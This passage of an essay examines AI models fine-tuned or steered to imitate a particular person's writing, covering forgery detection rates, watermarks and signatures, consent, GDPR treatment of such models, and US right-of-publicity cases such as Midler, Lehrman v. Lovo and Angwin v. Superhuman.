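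They scored programs by F1, which combines the share of a program's "same author" verdicts that are right with the share of real same-author pairs it finds. The maximum is 1. In the main datasets, half the pairs share an author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67.

The best program scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. Its score on reviews fell by about 0.2 when it had trained on stories or forum posts instead of reviews. The best score for comparing a review with a forum post was 0.77, and comparisons involving stories were harder. The columnist's 300 columns would therefore be a weaker basis for judging a condolence letter than for judging another column.

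The time between texts also had a large effect. For reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 when they were written less than a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine to ten years apart, barely better than always answering "same". For stories and forum posts, it fell by only about 0.08, but from a lower starting point. The effect of time could favour an imitator, because a control made from old emails might match old samples better than the office worker's current writing does.

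Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in verification performance for texts from 2023 to 2025, although earlier work they cite suggests that AI help could weaken verification too, by making different people's writing more alike. The data may have included little AI writing, because many fan-fiction writers dislike AI, and the researchers couldn't tell which texts involved it.

### How many flagged messages are forged

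A detector's error rates don't tell a recipient how likely a flagged message is to be forged. That also depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 10 are forged, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. The share of flagged messages that are forged is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where *p* is the share of all messages that are forged, *s* is the share of forgeries that the detector catches and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table uses Pangram's rates for prompted and fine-tuned literary imitations, 97% and 3%. It also shows what would happen with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about what Gemini 4 Carbon achieved:

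| Forgeries caught | False-alarm rate | Forged messages flagged | Genuine messages flagged | Share of flags that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 9.7 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.3 | 99.9 | 0.3% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 9.7 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 23% |

Only 0.1% of messages are forged, so with 1% false alarms, even the good detector flags about ten genuine messages for every forgery. The poor detector does little better than picking messages at random. A very low false-alarm rate makes a flag much more meaningful, but a detector that catches 3% of forgeries still misses nearly all of them.

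The table also assumes that people wrote all the genuine messages themselves. Suppose instead that 1,000 of them were drafted by chatbots or controls with the sender's permission. The detector in the third row would correctly flag about 970 of these as machine-made, along with the 9.7 forgeries. Only about 1% of the flagged messages would then be forged, even though the detector made almost no mistakes. As more people let AI write for them, detecting AI text will become less useful for finding forgeries.

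### Checks that do not read style

**Watermarks** are statistical patterns that an AI provider adds as the model chooses its words. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves, and the software makes the model favour one half. The split changes with the preceding token, so a reader doesn't notice it. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, *g*, among the total, *T*:

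$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Ordinary text scores around 0. Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 70%. A 450-word passage of about 600 tokens would then score 9.8, which practically never happens by chance. A 40-word message of about 54 tokens would score only 3. Roughly one in 500 ordinary messages of that length would score as high, so 10,000 of them would produce about 20 false alarms.

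A watermark shows that a text came from a particular provider's system, but not whether the person named as its author approved it. A missing watermark shows very little, because many models, including those people run on their own computers, don't add one.

**Provider logs** can show which control produced a text. A company that hosts the control and keeps its output can search for the message and see which account requested it and which adapter or prompt file was in use. A long message may have only one match, but a short one like "Fine by me, thx" could have thousands. The recipient can't search the logs without the company's help, and keeping everyone's output creates a privacy risk. A control that runs on someone's laptop may have no logs.

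**Digital signatures** work whether a person or a machine wrote the words. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient's software checks it with a matching public key. Changing a single character makes the check fail. The office worker could sign a reply that a control drafted to show that they approved it. But if the control can sign messages automatically, the signature no longer shows that the office worker read them. An unsigned message is suspicious only if the office worker normally signs everything, which few people do in texts to friends and family.

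**Confirmation through another channel** is the only one of these checks that involves asking the person directly whether they meant to send the message. A company can't phone about all 10,000 messages, but it could phone about the 110 that the better detector flagged at a 1% false alarm rate, and would uncover nine or ten forgeries. With the detector that catches 3% of forgeries, it would make about 100 calls and probably find none.

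## Consent to being modelled

Someone can call the office worker to find out whether they approved a particular message, but the answer doesn't show whether they agreed to the control used to write it. They could reasonably object to the control even if nobody ever used it to send anything.

### What the person would be agreeing to

"You can use my emails" leaves almost everything open. Valid consent would have to settle which texts go in, what the control is for, who may use it, for how long, and how the person can end the arrangement. For the office worker, the terms might look like this:

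| | Covered | Needs a new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Work emails sent since 2024 | Private chats with colleagues |
| Uses | Drafting replies to meeting requests | Negotiating pay, or resigning |
| Users | The office worker and an assistant | Whoever takes over the job |
| Duration | Until the office worker leaves | Any later use |
| Withdrawal | The employer deletes the control within a week of a request | Keeping a copy for the archive |

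The office worker would also need to understand what a control can do, which is hard to judge without seeing some of its output.

Withdrawal is the hardest term to honour. Deleting the emails doesn't disable the control, which works without them. Deleting the control does work if only one copy exists. This is easier with a LoRA adapter than with a general model, because the adapter is stored in its own file and the underlying model is unchanged. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that personal data can't easily be deleted from a trained model.

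A steering vector is small enough to email, and everyone who receives it can pass it on. Someone can also merge an adapter into the model's weights, or use the control to generate thousands of messages and train a second control on them. A person who asks for deletion can't check whether any of this has happened. It is safer to keep the control on one company's servers and let users send requests to it. The company can then switch it off if the person withdraws consent, although a determined user might already have saved enough output to train a copy.

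### When a digital duplicate is permissible

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a test for "digital duplicates", their term for partial recreations of real people that can act with some independence. A control that answers email would qualify. They consider it permissible to make and use a duplicate if:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
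- it does at least some good, by a standard other people could accept;
- those who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person.

For Danaher and Nyholm, informed consent means that the person knows who is copying them and why, can try the duplicate before anyone else does, and can veto its release. Using the duplicate for a new purpose requires new consent, and the person can withdraw consent at any time.

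The office worker's control would pass if its replies to meeting requests were labelled as written by software. A condolence letter would fail the last condition even with consent and a label, because the recipient wants to know that the office worker took the trouble to write. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that reducing the risks is the hardest condition to meet, since digital files are easy to copy.

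They present the five conditions as enough to make a duplicate permissible, but don't claim that every acceptable duplicate must meet them all. This matters for ghostwriting, where readers often don't know who wrote the words but few people think the client has done anything terrible. A permissible duplicate may still be unwise. They think the GPT-3 model of Daniel Dennett met the conditions. Dennett had agreed to it, though he also wanted governments to outlaw "counterfeit people" in general.

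*Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible approach that judges each use by its harm and proportionality. The weight of permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access would vary between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This allows for cases where nobody can ask the person for permission, but it also lets a company argue that permission matters less in its own field.

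Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* argues that Danaher and Nyholm's conditions need enforceable legal rights and suitable data systems to support them. That seems right, particularly for withdrawal, because a right to withdraw is of little use to a person who can't find out who has the file.

### Does publishing a text permit modelling its author?

Someone who made a control from the columnist's work without asking might argue as follows:

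1. An author who publishes a text lets anyone read it and learn from it.
2. Readers may use what they learn to write like the author.
3. Making a control is the same thing, except that a machine does the learning.
4. So the author has already permitted the control.

The argument against requiring consent is strong. Writers have always learned by imitation, and a general duty to ask first would let authors block parodists and researchers who study their prose.

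The first premise holds for columns but not for emails, which the office worker sent to particular people. The second is true of human readers. The argument fails at the third. A student needs years to learn to write like the columnist, mixes the style with their own habits, and can't hand the skill to a thousand strangers. A control has none of these limits. The columnist accepted human imitators by publishing, but could hardly have foreseen a control when writing the older columns.

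In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB says that putting personal data on an open web page is not consent to scraping for a specific purpose. Neither is leaving out a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. The EDPB therefore rejects the argument that anyone who publishes today agrees because everyone now knows what happens to public text. It does accept that people who post on an open platform that warns them about scraping can reasonably expect AI developers to use their posts.

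People can expect something without agreeing to it, just as someone who parks on a rough street may expect a broken window. Publication makes some uses of a writer's work, such as training a general model on millions of authors, less surprising and so easier to justify on grounds other than consent. It does not amount to permission to make a substitute for one of those authors.

### If no one owns a style, does anyone need to ask?

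Another argument is that nobody needs permission to make a control, because a control uses only style, nobody owns a style, and people need permission only to use what someone owns. This argument doesn't depend on publication, so it would cover the office worker too.

Leaving the law aside for now, the first premise, that nobody owns a style, is right. If the first person to write in short sentences had owned that style, everyone who used it later would have needed a licence. Styles also overlap, and more than half of what Sui and colleagues found in individual adapters was common to many users. An owner of the columnist's style would therefore own a good part of other people's styles. And if two columnists write alike, it isn't clear which of them could give permission.

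The second premise is false because we ask permission partly because of how an act affects a person. A stranger who collects and sells facts about someone, such as their history of cancer or the time they leave for work, wrongs them without taking any property, since nobody owns such facts. The third premise is also doubtful, because the maker needs the person's texts, and an adapter trained on them may keep phone numbers, opinions and favourite subjects.

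Someone who trains a model on the 300 columns still needs the columnist's permission, even though a young journalist who happens to write like the columnist does not. The model's control is derived from the columns and is meant to produce new ones.

One of these reasons can apply without the other. Suppose a company pays a mimic to write 300 pastiches of the columnist and trains an adapter on those. The adapter contains none of the columnist's sentences, so any complaint about the texts no longer applies. The pastiches alone would have been ordinary imitation, but the adapter lets the company produce unlimited new columns that readers will take for the columnist's, and that is probably the more serious complaint.

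### Hard cases

Chat logs contain other people's words. To learn how an office worker answers a manager, a model needs the manager's messages too, and the office worker can't consent on the manager's behalf. Leaving out the incoming messages protects the manager, but then the model can't learn who each reply was for. A short description, such as "manager wants the report early", could replace each incoming message. Even then, a message the office worker wrote, such as "Sorry to hear about your mum's operation", can reveal an illness in a colleague's family.

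An employer already holds its staff's messages and has a real interest in them because it paid for the work they record. Qian and Yu argue in *When workers become 'skills'* (2026) that wages pay for labour, not for the judgement and ways of acting that a worker has developed through experience. They cite reports that Chinese firms trained digital workers on former employees' chat histories, and that Meta recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI systems.

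Qian and Yu see three gaps in the rules. The rules don't make clear who owns such knowledge. Former employees often can't refuse its reuse or share in the benefits. And people may treat a skill's output as the worker's own judgement, though the worker can't correct it. Qian and Yu want companies, unions and workers to negotiate over use and benefits, within a framework set by governments.

Qian and Yu acknowledge that it is often hard to tell what a worker learned from the organisation and what they brought with them. A rougher distinction, between COLLEAGUE.SKILL's two files, may be good enough. The employer has a much better claim to the file on working methods, because it needs to know how the office worker checks an invoice, but it is hard to think of a business reason for needing their jokes. Asking staff to sign a consent form doesn't help much if they could lose their job for refusing.

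A dead author can't be asked for consent. The makers of the Zhang Xuefeng skill worked from books, interviews and other public material. Danaher and Nyholm think people keep some interest in how others use their identity after they die, but that this interest fades with time. They suggest a waiting period for duplicates made without the person's prior consent, by analogy with copyright, which typically lasts about 70 years after death, with exceptions such as research on public figures. The analogy with copyright is loose. Bad advice in Zhang's name would do most damage in the first few years, while families still trust him, so a shorter period might prevent most of the harm.

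**Private use** divides opinion more. One argument for allowing it is that talking to a simulation at home is no worse than imagining an argument with a former partner or throwing darts at a picture of one's boss. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* accepts that nobody can have a right against being imagined, but objects that a simulation makes someone's identity into an interactive thing outside the user's mind. Being able to keep, copy or share the simulation makes this worse, but is not the main objection. Danaher and Nyholm rely more on the practical points that a duplicate requires more personal data than a picture and may not stay private.

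The practical points carry less weight if the user works offline and deletes the file afterwards. The objection about identity applies even if nothing leaks, but anyone who raises it has to explain why a diary of invented conversations with the former partner is acceptable. The best answer is probably that the diarist writes both sides, whereas a simulation made from someone's intimate messages generates its own replies. That difference may not be enough to make every private simulation wrong. I find the case against making one from messages the person sent in confidence much clearer.

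**A writer who changes their mind** might want to withdraw the control or only correct it. Suppose the columnist licenses a control to a publisher and later comes to support the railway line they had opposed for years. The control will keep producing text that opposes the line. The publisher could fairly say that it paid for the control, and that authors can't recall their old books when they change their views. But the control produces new statements in the author's name every day, unlike an old book, which records what the author once thought. A notice period would reasonably protect the publisher's investment, but a permanent licence would go too far. In the meantime, the publisher could at least state the date of the latest column used to build the control.

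### When a control counts as personal data

Data protection law comes closest to a consent rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes information relating to an identified or identifiable living person to have a lawful ground. The office worker's emails clearly count as such information, but it is less obvious that the control does.

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data about the people whose data they were trained on. One of its examples is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their speaking voice. An adapter trained on the office worker's emails to mimic their writing seems to fit the same reasoning, though the EDPB doesn't discuss written style.

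The opinion covers only models trained on personal data. Steering vectors are usually made by subtracting one set of model activations from another, and skill files by describing the person's writing, so the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are more useful for these. The guidelines set out two questions: whether the information relates to a person by its content, purpose or effect, and whether someone can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used.

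A vector labelled with the office worker's name easily meets both tests. Without the label, it probably still relates to them, because its purpose is to reproduce their writing. A colleague who saw some of its output might recognise the writer, and the EDPB lists friends and colleagues among those who may be able to identify someone. The EDPB also accepts behavioural traits as a means of identification, such as "the one with the northern accent".

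Whether the file is personal data can depend on who holds it. It might be anonymous to a stranger who has no way of finding the writer, but personal data to the writer's employer. If the stranger is likely to pass it to someone who could identify the writer, it counts as personal data for the stranger too. The answer also depends on how well the control captures the writer's voice. A vector that mostly separates human prose from a chatbot's might identify nobody, so it could fall outside rules that apply to a more accurate one.

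A file that describes how a named employee thinks and writes is plainly information about that employee. Qian and Yu think that tacit knowledge largely falls outside data protection law, but that may be true only of general methods, such as one for checking invoices.

### Lawful grounds and erasure

Consent is only one of the GDPR's lawful grounds for processing personal data. AI developers who scrape the web often rely on legitimate interest instead, which has three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no equally effective but less intrusive alternative. The person's interests and rights must not outweigh the legitimate interest. An employer that wants to preserve its procedures would struggle to meet the second condition if it also copied an office worker's writing style, because a handbook would serve the purpose.

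The draft scraping guidelines give two examples of the balancing test for legitimate interest. A company that collects online recordings to build a voice generator, with no protection against misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. A company that builds a general text model usually can, if it uses only text that people have clearly made public, respects copyright objections and adds safeguards against memorisation and harmful output. A control for one columnist falls between these examples. It uses public text, but it singles out one person, who has more to lose from it than any one author has from a general model. Columns and emails may also reveal political opinions or illness, and the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a further exception applies.

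If someone made a control unlawfully, the person it models can ask for its erasure, and regulators can also order erasure themselves. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, they may order the deletion of part of the dataset, all of it or the model itself, depending on what is proportionate. Deleting one person's adapter destroys far less than deleting a general model, so it should rarely be disproportionate. The difficulty is finding every copy, as it is when someone withdraws consent.

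The GDPR doesn't protect the dead and exempts purely personal or household activity, so it gives little help with two of the hard cases.

The rules may also change. Both 2026 guidelines are drafts. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's member states agreed in October 2026 that developers should be able to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. noyb, a privacy campaign group, calls the plan "digital expropriation". White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would keep the existing definition of personal data. Someone making a control for one person would presumably still have to weigh that person's interests, because the proposal refers to the existing ground of legitimate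 interest.

### Providers, hosts and enforcement

Company rules mostly concern deception and likeness. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They mentioned photorealistic images and speaking voices, so it is unclear whether they also covered prose. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibited using its models to convince people that they were communicating with a human when they weren't. A forged message would break that rule, but an openly labelled control made without consent might not.

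Hosts can remove files, but the files may reappear elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts adapters for image models, banned adapters that depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded thousands of the banned adapters to Hugging Face. Text adapters would be no harder to move.

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines explain that a contractual promise is weaker than a legal ban because the parties can revise or ignore it. A provider can close an account or delete a control on its own servers, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded model. Hosts could at least require uploaders to say whose texts they used and to show that the person agreed. Companies that use other people's adapters have a reason to want this information, because the EDPB expects a company deploying someone else's model to check that the developer didn't process personal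 data unlawfully.

Qian and Yu describe a draft Chinese regulation on digital humans that spreads duties more widely, among technology providers, service providers, users and distribution platforms. Users would share responsibility for disclosing identity, reviewing content and responding to risks. Such rules could work against a company that sells a clone of its former accountant, but they would do little about someone who secretly keeps a simulation of a former partner on a laptop.

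## Whether the right of publicity covers a way of writing

A right of publicity dispute about a control starts with whether someone used a person's identity for gain, whereas a GDPR dispute starts with whether the file relates to an identifiable person. In the United States, the right of publicity comes mainly from state law. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes an essay by the journalist Julia Angwin, who counts at least 25 states with publicity statutes similar to the one she is suing under.

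None of the court decisions described below is about prose style, so any answer for the columnist or the office worker has to rely on analogy.

### What a claimant has to prove

California has a common-law version of the right, which judges developed, and a statutory one in section 3344 of its Civil Code. New York has only statutes, including sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law. Angwin's lawyers give the California elements in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), and Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, gives New York's:

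| | California common law | California section 3344 | New York sections 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | The person's identity, by taking their name or likeness | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice of a living person |
| Purpose | The defendant's advantage | In products, or to advertise or sell something | Advertising or trade, within New York |
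| Missing consent | Any consent | Prior consent | Written consent |
| Also needed | Injury to the person | Knowing use | Nothing further |

None of the three lists includes fame. The claimant also doesn't have to show that the defendant fooled anyone, so a label saying that the columnist didn't write a text won't defeat a claim by itself.

Both statutes include the word "voice", which people also use to describe a writer's style. A lawyer for the columnist could point out that Oetken read the word broadly in New York's statute because the statute doesn't refer to any particular medium. But he was discussing speech, and his examples of the traits that make up a voice were tone and pitch. He also notes that judges are supposed to read the statute narrowly. The columnist would probably do better under California's common law, which protects "identity", a word judges have already interpreted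 very broadly.

### Identity without a name or a face

Courts began stretching the right of publicity in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency had asked Bette Midler's manager whether she would sing one of her hits in a car commercial. When he refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as she could. The advert didn't use Midler's name or picture, and the agency had permission to use the song. The federal appeals court held that section 3344 didn't apply, because the "voice" in the advert was the backing singer's. But it held that Midler could still sue under the common law, because a company that deliberately imitates the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product has taken something that belongs to the singer.

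*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) followed the same reasoning, and it matters more for writers. Tom Waits, who refused to do commercials, sued over a radio advert for corn chips in which an imitator copied his gravelly singing. He won more than $2 million. The defendants argued on appeal that the jury might have found against them for copying his musical style. The appeals court disagreed, partly because Waits's lawyer had accepted at trial that nobody can own a style. The trial judge had also told the jurors that the advert had to make people who knew Waits's singing believe he was performing, not just remind them of him.

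In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the court extended the right of publicity beyond sound. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The court held that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under section 3344, but it allowed her common-law claim because viewers could tell whom the robot represented. No single detail identified her, but the combination did. When the court refused to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that his colleagues had given celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them.

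In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), a court applying Michigan law also treated a phrase as part of a person's identity. It sided with the talk-show host Johnny Carson against a company that had named its toilets after "Here's Johnny," the phrase that introduced him every night. Of these cases, this is the closest to a claim over wording, but the catchphrase included Carson's first name and was much more specific than a habit of writing short sentences.

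### Cloned speaking voices in court

*Lehrman v. Lovo* applied New York's statute to AI clones. According to the two voice actors who sued, buyers on the freelance site Fiverr paid Paul Lehrman $1,200 and Linnea Sage $400 for recordings, and promised to use them only for research or internal test scripts. The buyers worked for Lovo, which sells computer-generated narration. Lovo offered its subscribers clones of the actors' voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

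In July 2025 Oetken allowed the actors' claims under sections 50 and 51 to go ahead. Their contract and consumer protection claims also survived, as did a copyright claim over Lovo's use of one of Sage's actual recordings. He dismissed most of the rest, though he let them redraft a copyright claim about training. At that stage a judge must assume the claimants' allegations are true, so he didn't decide whether Lovo had broken the law.

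Lovo's main defence was that New York's separate provision on digital replicas of dead people implied that living people had no such protection. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a portrait. He reasoned that sections 50 and 51 protect a person's identity, so what matters is whether people can recognise the person. He found no good reason to treat a cloned voice differently from an animated face. He therefore accepted a claim under New York's statute over a "voice" that the claimant hadn't used to speak the words, although the *Midler* court had refused to accept a similar claim under California's.

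New York judges regularly dismiss claims about fictional characters who merely share some traits with a real person. Oetken distinguished those cases because Lovo had allegedly copied the actors' entire voices, not just a tone or a pitch. Giving the clones invented names didn't help Lovo. By analogy, a steering vector that only makes prose more ornate copies one trait, while an adapter trained on all 300 columns is meant to copy the writer's whole manner. The analogy is imperfect because the statute explicitly protects "voice" but doesn't mention prose style.

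The other part concerns the one-year deadline for suing, which normally runs from when the defendant first publishes the material. Oetken thought that a clone might restart that period because the software keeps producing new recordings. A control used to generate a new column every morning would seem to have the same effect.

The actors' trademark claims failed because a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and the actors' voices were mainly the product itself. A columnist would face a similar problem, because a newspaper that pays for a column is buying the prose. The columnist's name works as a brand much more clearly than the writing style does.

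A newer case tests how much of a performer the right covers. In September 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, which makes song-generating software. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that they accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, 2026) explains that the musicians rely on the right of publicity and make no copyright claim. They allege that Suno stores "voiceprints", which record features such as pitch and breathing, and uses an artist's name as a "retrieval key". In their example, the prompt "Jason Isbell" produced a song called "Paper Bell" in an imitation of Isbell's singing. Suno replies that its product is meant for making original music and that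 it blocks prompts containing artists' names. The musicians say users can easily get around the block.

The retrieval-key argument could matter for prose, because people also get imitations by typing a writer's name into a chat assistant. The company's system uses the name to produce the output, even if the output never mentions the writer. The voiceprint argument is less useful to writers, since it rests on measurements of sound. One of the four musicians, Eduardo Calle, is a jazz saxophonist. If his claim covers how he plays as well as his name, the court may have to decide whether a learned manner of performing can be part of someone's identity. That question would be closer to the one about prose style than anything in *Midler*.

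### Can prose identify a person?

The columnist's lawyer would begin with *White* and argue that if a wig and a game board can evoke a person's identity, 800 words of recognisable prose can too. Many readers would recognise a favourite columnist from an unsigned piece more reliably than they would recognise a game-show presenter from a robot in a wig. The reasoning in *Midler* also seems to fit a publisher that asks the columnist for a weekly column, gets turned down, and trains a model on the old ones instead. In both cases the company knows whose work it wants and copies it to avoid needing that person's agreement.

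The evidence that writers differ is good, but some of it is legally irrelevant. The word "upon" helped researchers identify Hamilton, but readers don't think of him when they see it. The cases depend on whether people recognise the person, so a claim would need evidence that readers do. A fair test would show regular readers unsigned texts on subjects the columnist never covers, mix in work by similar columnists, and ask who wrote each one without offering a list of names. If readers recognised the columnist only when the subject was railways, the content confound would explain the result.

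No study described so far has run that test. The Daniel Dennett experiment comes closest, but the experts already knew one of the five answers was his. The instruction in *Waits* would require readers to come across a text without being told anything and believe the columnist had written it.

The argument against the columnist is stronger. *Waits* is the only one of these decisions in which style came up directly, and even the winning side agreed that style was free to copy. A singer's sound also depends partly on the body, whereas writers learn style largely from each other. Because styles overlap, a right over the columnist's style would also restrict people who had never read the column.

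Oetken raised a similar worry when he rejected the trademark claims: under the actors' theory, Lehrman could sue a new voice actor who happened to sound like him. He also warned about rights in identity that people can sell, citing a case in which the Cousteau Society stopped the explorer Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. A right over prose could be more harmful, since a columnist who sold it to a newspaper and then resigned might have to deliberately write less well to avoid a lawsuit.

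*Midler* and *Waits* covered only deliberate imitation used to sell something, so a journalist who happened to write like the columnist would be safe under the same rule. But most writers who learn by imitation do it deliberately, and many of them sell the result. Judges would need a way to distinguish a young novelist influenced by Hemingway from a company with a Hemingway adapter. They could draw the line at machine copying, but neither case did so, and both imitators were human.

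A court following these decisions would probably not protect a written voice by itself. It might well protect one that appears with other clues, such as the columnist's catchphrases and usual newspaper and weekly slot, if together they leave readers in no doubt who is meant.

### Angwin v. Superhuman

The first major lawsuit over AI and writers' identities, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, barely addresses writing style. Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, launched Expert Review in August 2025 for customers who pay $12 a month. According to Angwin, a customer who submitted a draft would see a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Comments then appeared beside the text under her name, including "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and the customer could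 insert an example of the suggested wording. The feature also used the names of Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

Angwin sued on 11 March 2026, two days after another journalist reported that the tool was using writers' names. Her lawyers make four claims: California's common-law right, section 3344, New York's sections 50 and 51, and unjust enrichment, or profiting unfairly at her expense. The proposed class is everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman used for Expert Review without consent, which she believes is at least hundreds of people. A subclass covers those who lived in New York.

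The class definition shows how much the case depends on names, because it excludes writers whose work shaped the comments but whose names didn't appear beside them. Angwin also objects that Grammarly analysed her published work to guess what advice she would give, and that she might disagree with the advice. But without a name attached, the comments wouldn't identify her or anyone else, since any editor might write "Sharpen the opening".

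Angwin's case on New York's first element is fairly simple because Superhuman put her name inside a paid product. The company could still argue that it was truthfully crediting a source of ideas, not using her name for trade. Her fourth claim, for unjust enrichment, looks weaker. Oetken dismissed the Lovo actors' unjust enrichment claim because New York's statute displaces such claims when they concern the use of someone's identity. Angwin might avoid that result if the court applies California law to her claim.

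After widespread criticism, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said that the company was disabling the tool while it worked out how to let experts control how it represented them. He also said that Angwin's legal claims had no merit and that the company would fight them, according to Language Log. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the tool named dead as well as living academics. Sections 50 and 51 protect only the living. The case, No. 26-cv-02005, is before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists only the original filing, and no judge appears to have ruled on the claims.

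Mehrotra defended using the names in a podcast interview quoted in *Sloppelgängers*, arguing that people whose work is used deserve attribution. Many writers would agree with that as a general principle. But Superhuman would probably have been legally safer if it had used the same work and credited nobody, and the writers would have been no better off.

### Free speech and the other defences

The right of publicity restricts what people can publish, so it has to leave room for free speech. New York's statute doesn't cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, as Oetken notes, and Lovo didn't argue that its clones qualified as either. Section 3344 exempts uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. A newspaper could therefore print a sample from the columnist's control in an article about AI imitation, with the columnist's name in the headline.

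California judges also protect transformative uses. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist sold T-shirts with a realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The state's supreme court ruled against him because he hadn't added enough to turn the likeness into his own expression. Two years later, the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms.

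A faithful control looks much more like the T-shirt. The control's maker wants it to add as little as possible, so better imitation weakens the transformative-use defence. *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013) suggests that the defence might fail even though every column the control writes is new and may cover subjects the columnist never touched. The company's college football game left out the players' names but gave one character a real quarterback's number, build, home state and style of play. Users could play matches that had never happened, yet the defence failed because the game showed the quarterback doing what he was known for. The same reasoning could apply to a control that writes columns, since that is what a columnist is known for.

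Copyright preemption may be the hardest defence for a writer to overcome. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Oetken dealt with this argument in a footnote, because New York's statute protects a person's identity and copyright doesn't cover the sound of someone's speech. Written texts, however, are a core subject of copyright. Federal law leaves style free for others to use, and courts have held that the Act can override state claims even over parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. A defendant would argue that the columnist is asking a state court to restrict the use of a style that Congress left free.

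The columnist could answer that the claim is about using a person to sell a product, which copyright doesn't address. That answer is convincing when the product carries the columnist's name. But when the product takes only the columnist's way of writing, the claim is hard to distinguish from a copyright in style.

### Five uses of a control

Suppose that the columnist and the office worker live in New York or California, and that neither has agreed to anything.

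A company sells access to a control under the columnist's name for $12 a month. This is the strongest case under all three versions of the right, because the name sells the product. A notice that the columnist isn't involved might prevent confusion, but the company would still lack consent. Oetken thought that Lovo's subscribers could also be liable under New York's statute for using the clones commercially, and a magazine that advertised columns from this control under the columnist's name could be in the same position.

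The company then renames the same control "The Grumpy Commuter" and deletes every mention of the columnist. Neither statute lists anything that the company is still openly using. Invented names didn't protect Lovo, but Lovo was still using cloned speaking voices, which the statute in that case lists. Under California's common law, the columnist would have to show that readers still recognise the columnist, ideally from more than style. A cartoon of the columnist's hat and a promise of "the railway column you grew up with" would help, as would evidence that typing the columnist's real name into the company's search box still brings up the control. Without clues like these, the claim would probably fail.

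If a reader makes a control at home and uses it to write columns that nobody else sees, New York's statute and section 3344 don't apply, because the reader isn't advertising or selling anything. California's common law requires only an "advantage", which need not be money, but an injury would be hard to prove when nobody else has seen the text. A former partner likewise has little protection against being simulated in private, because their complaint is about intimacy and confidence, and the right of publicity deals mainly with commerce.

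A satirical website might use the control to write columns that blame the railways for unrelated problems, such as the weather, and publish them under an obviously silly version of the columnist's name. This is likely to be lawful, even if the website earns money from it, because the columns comment on the columnist and exaggerate the original. The answer would change if a bus company used the same joke to sell tickets. Samsung argued that its robot was a parody, but lost because the joke mainly served to sell video recorders.

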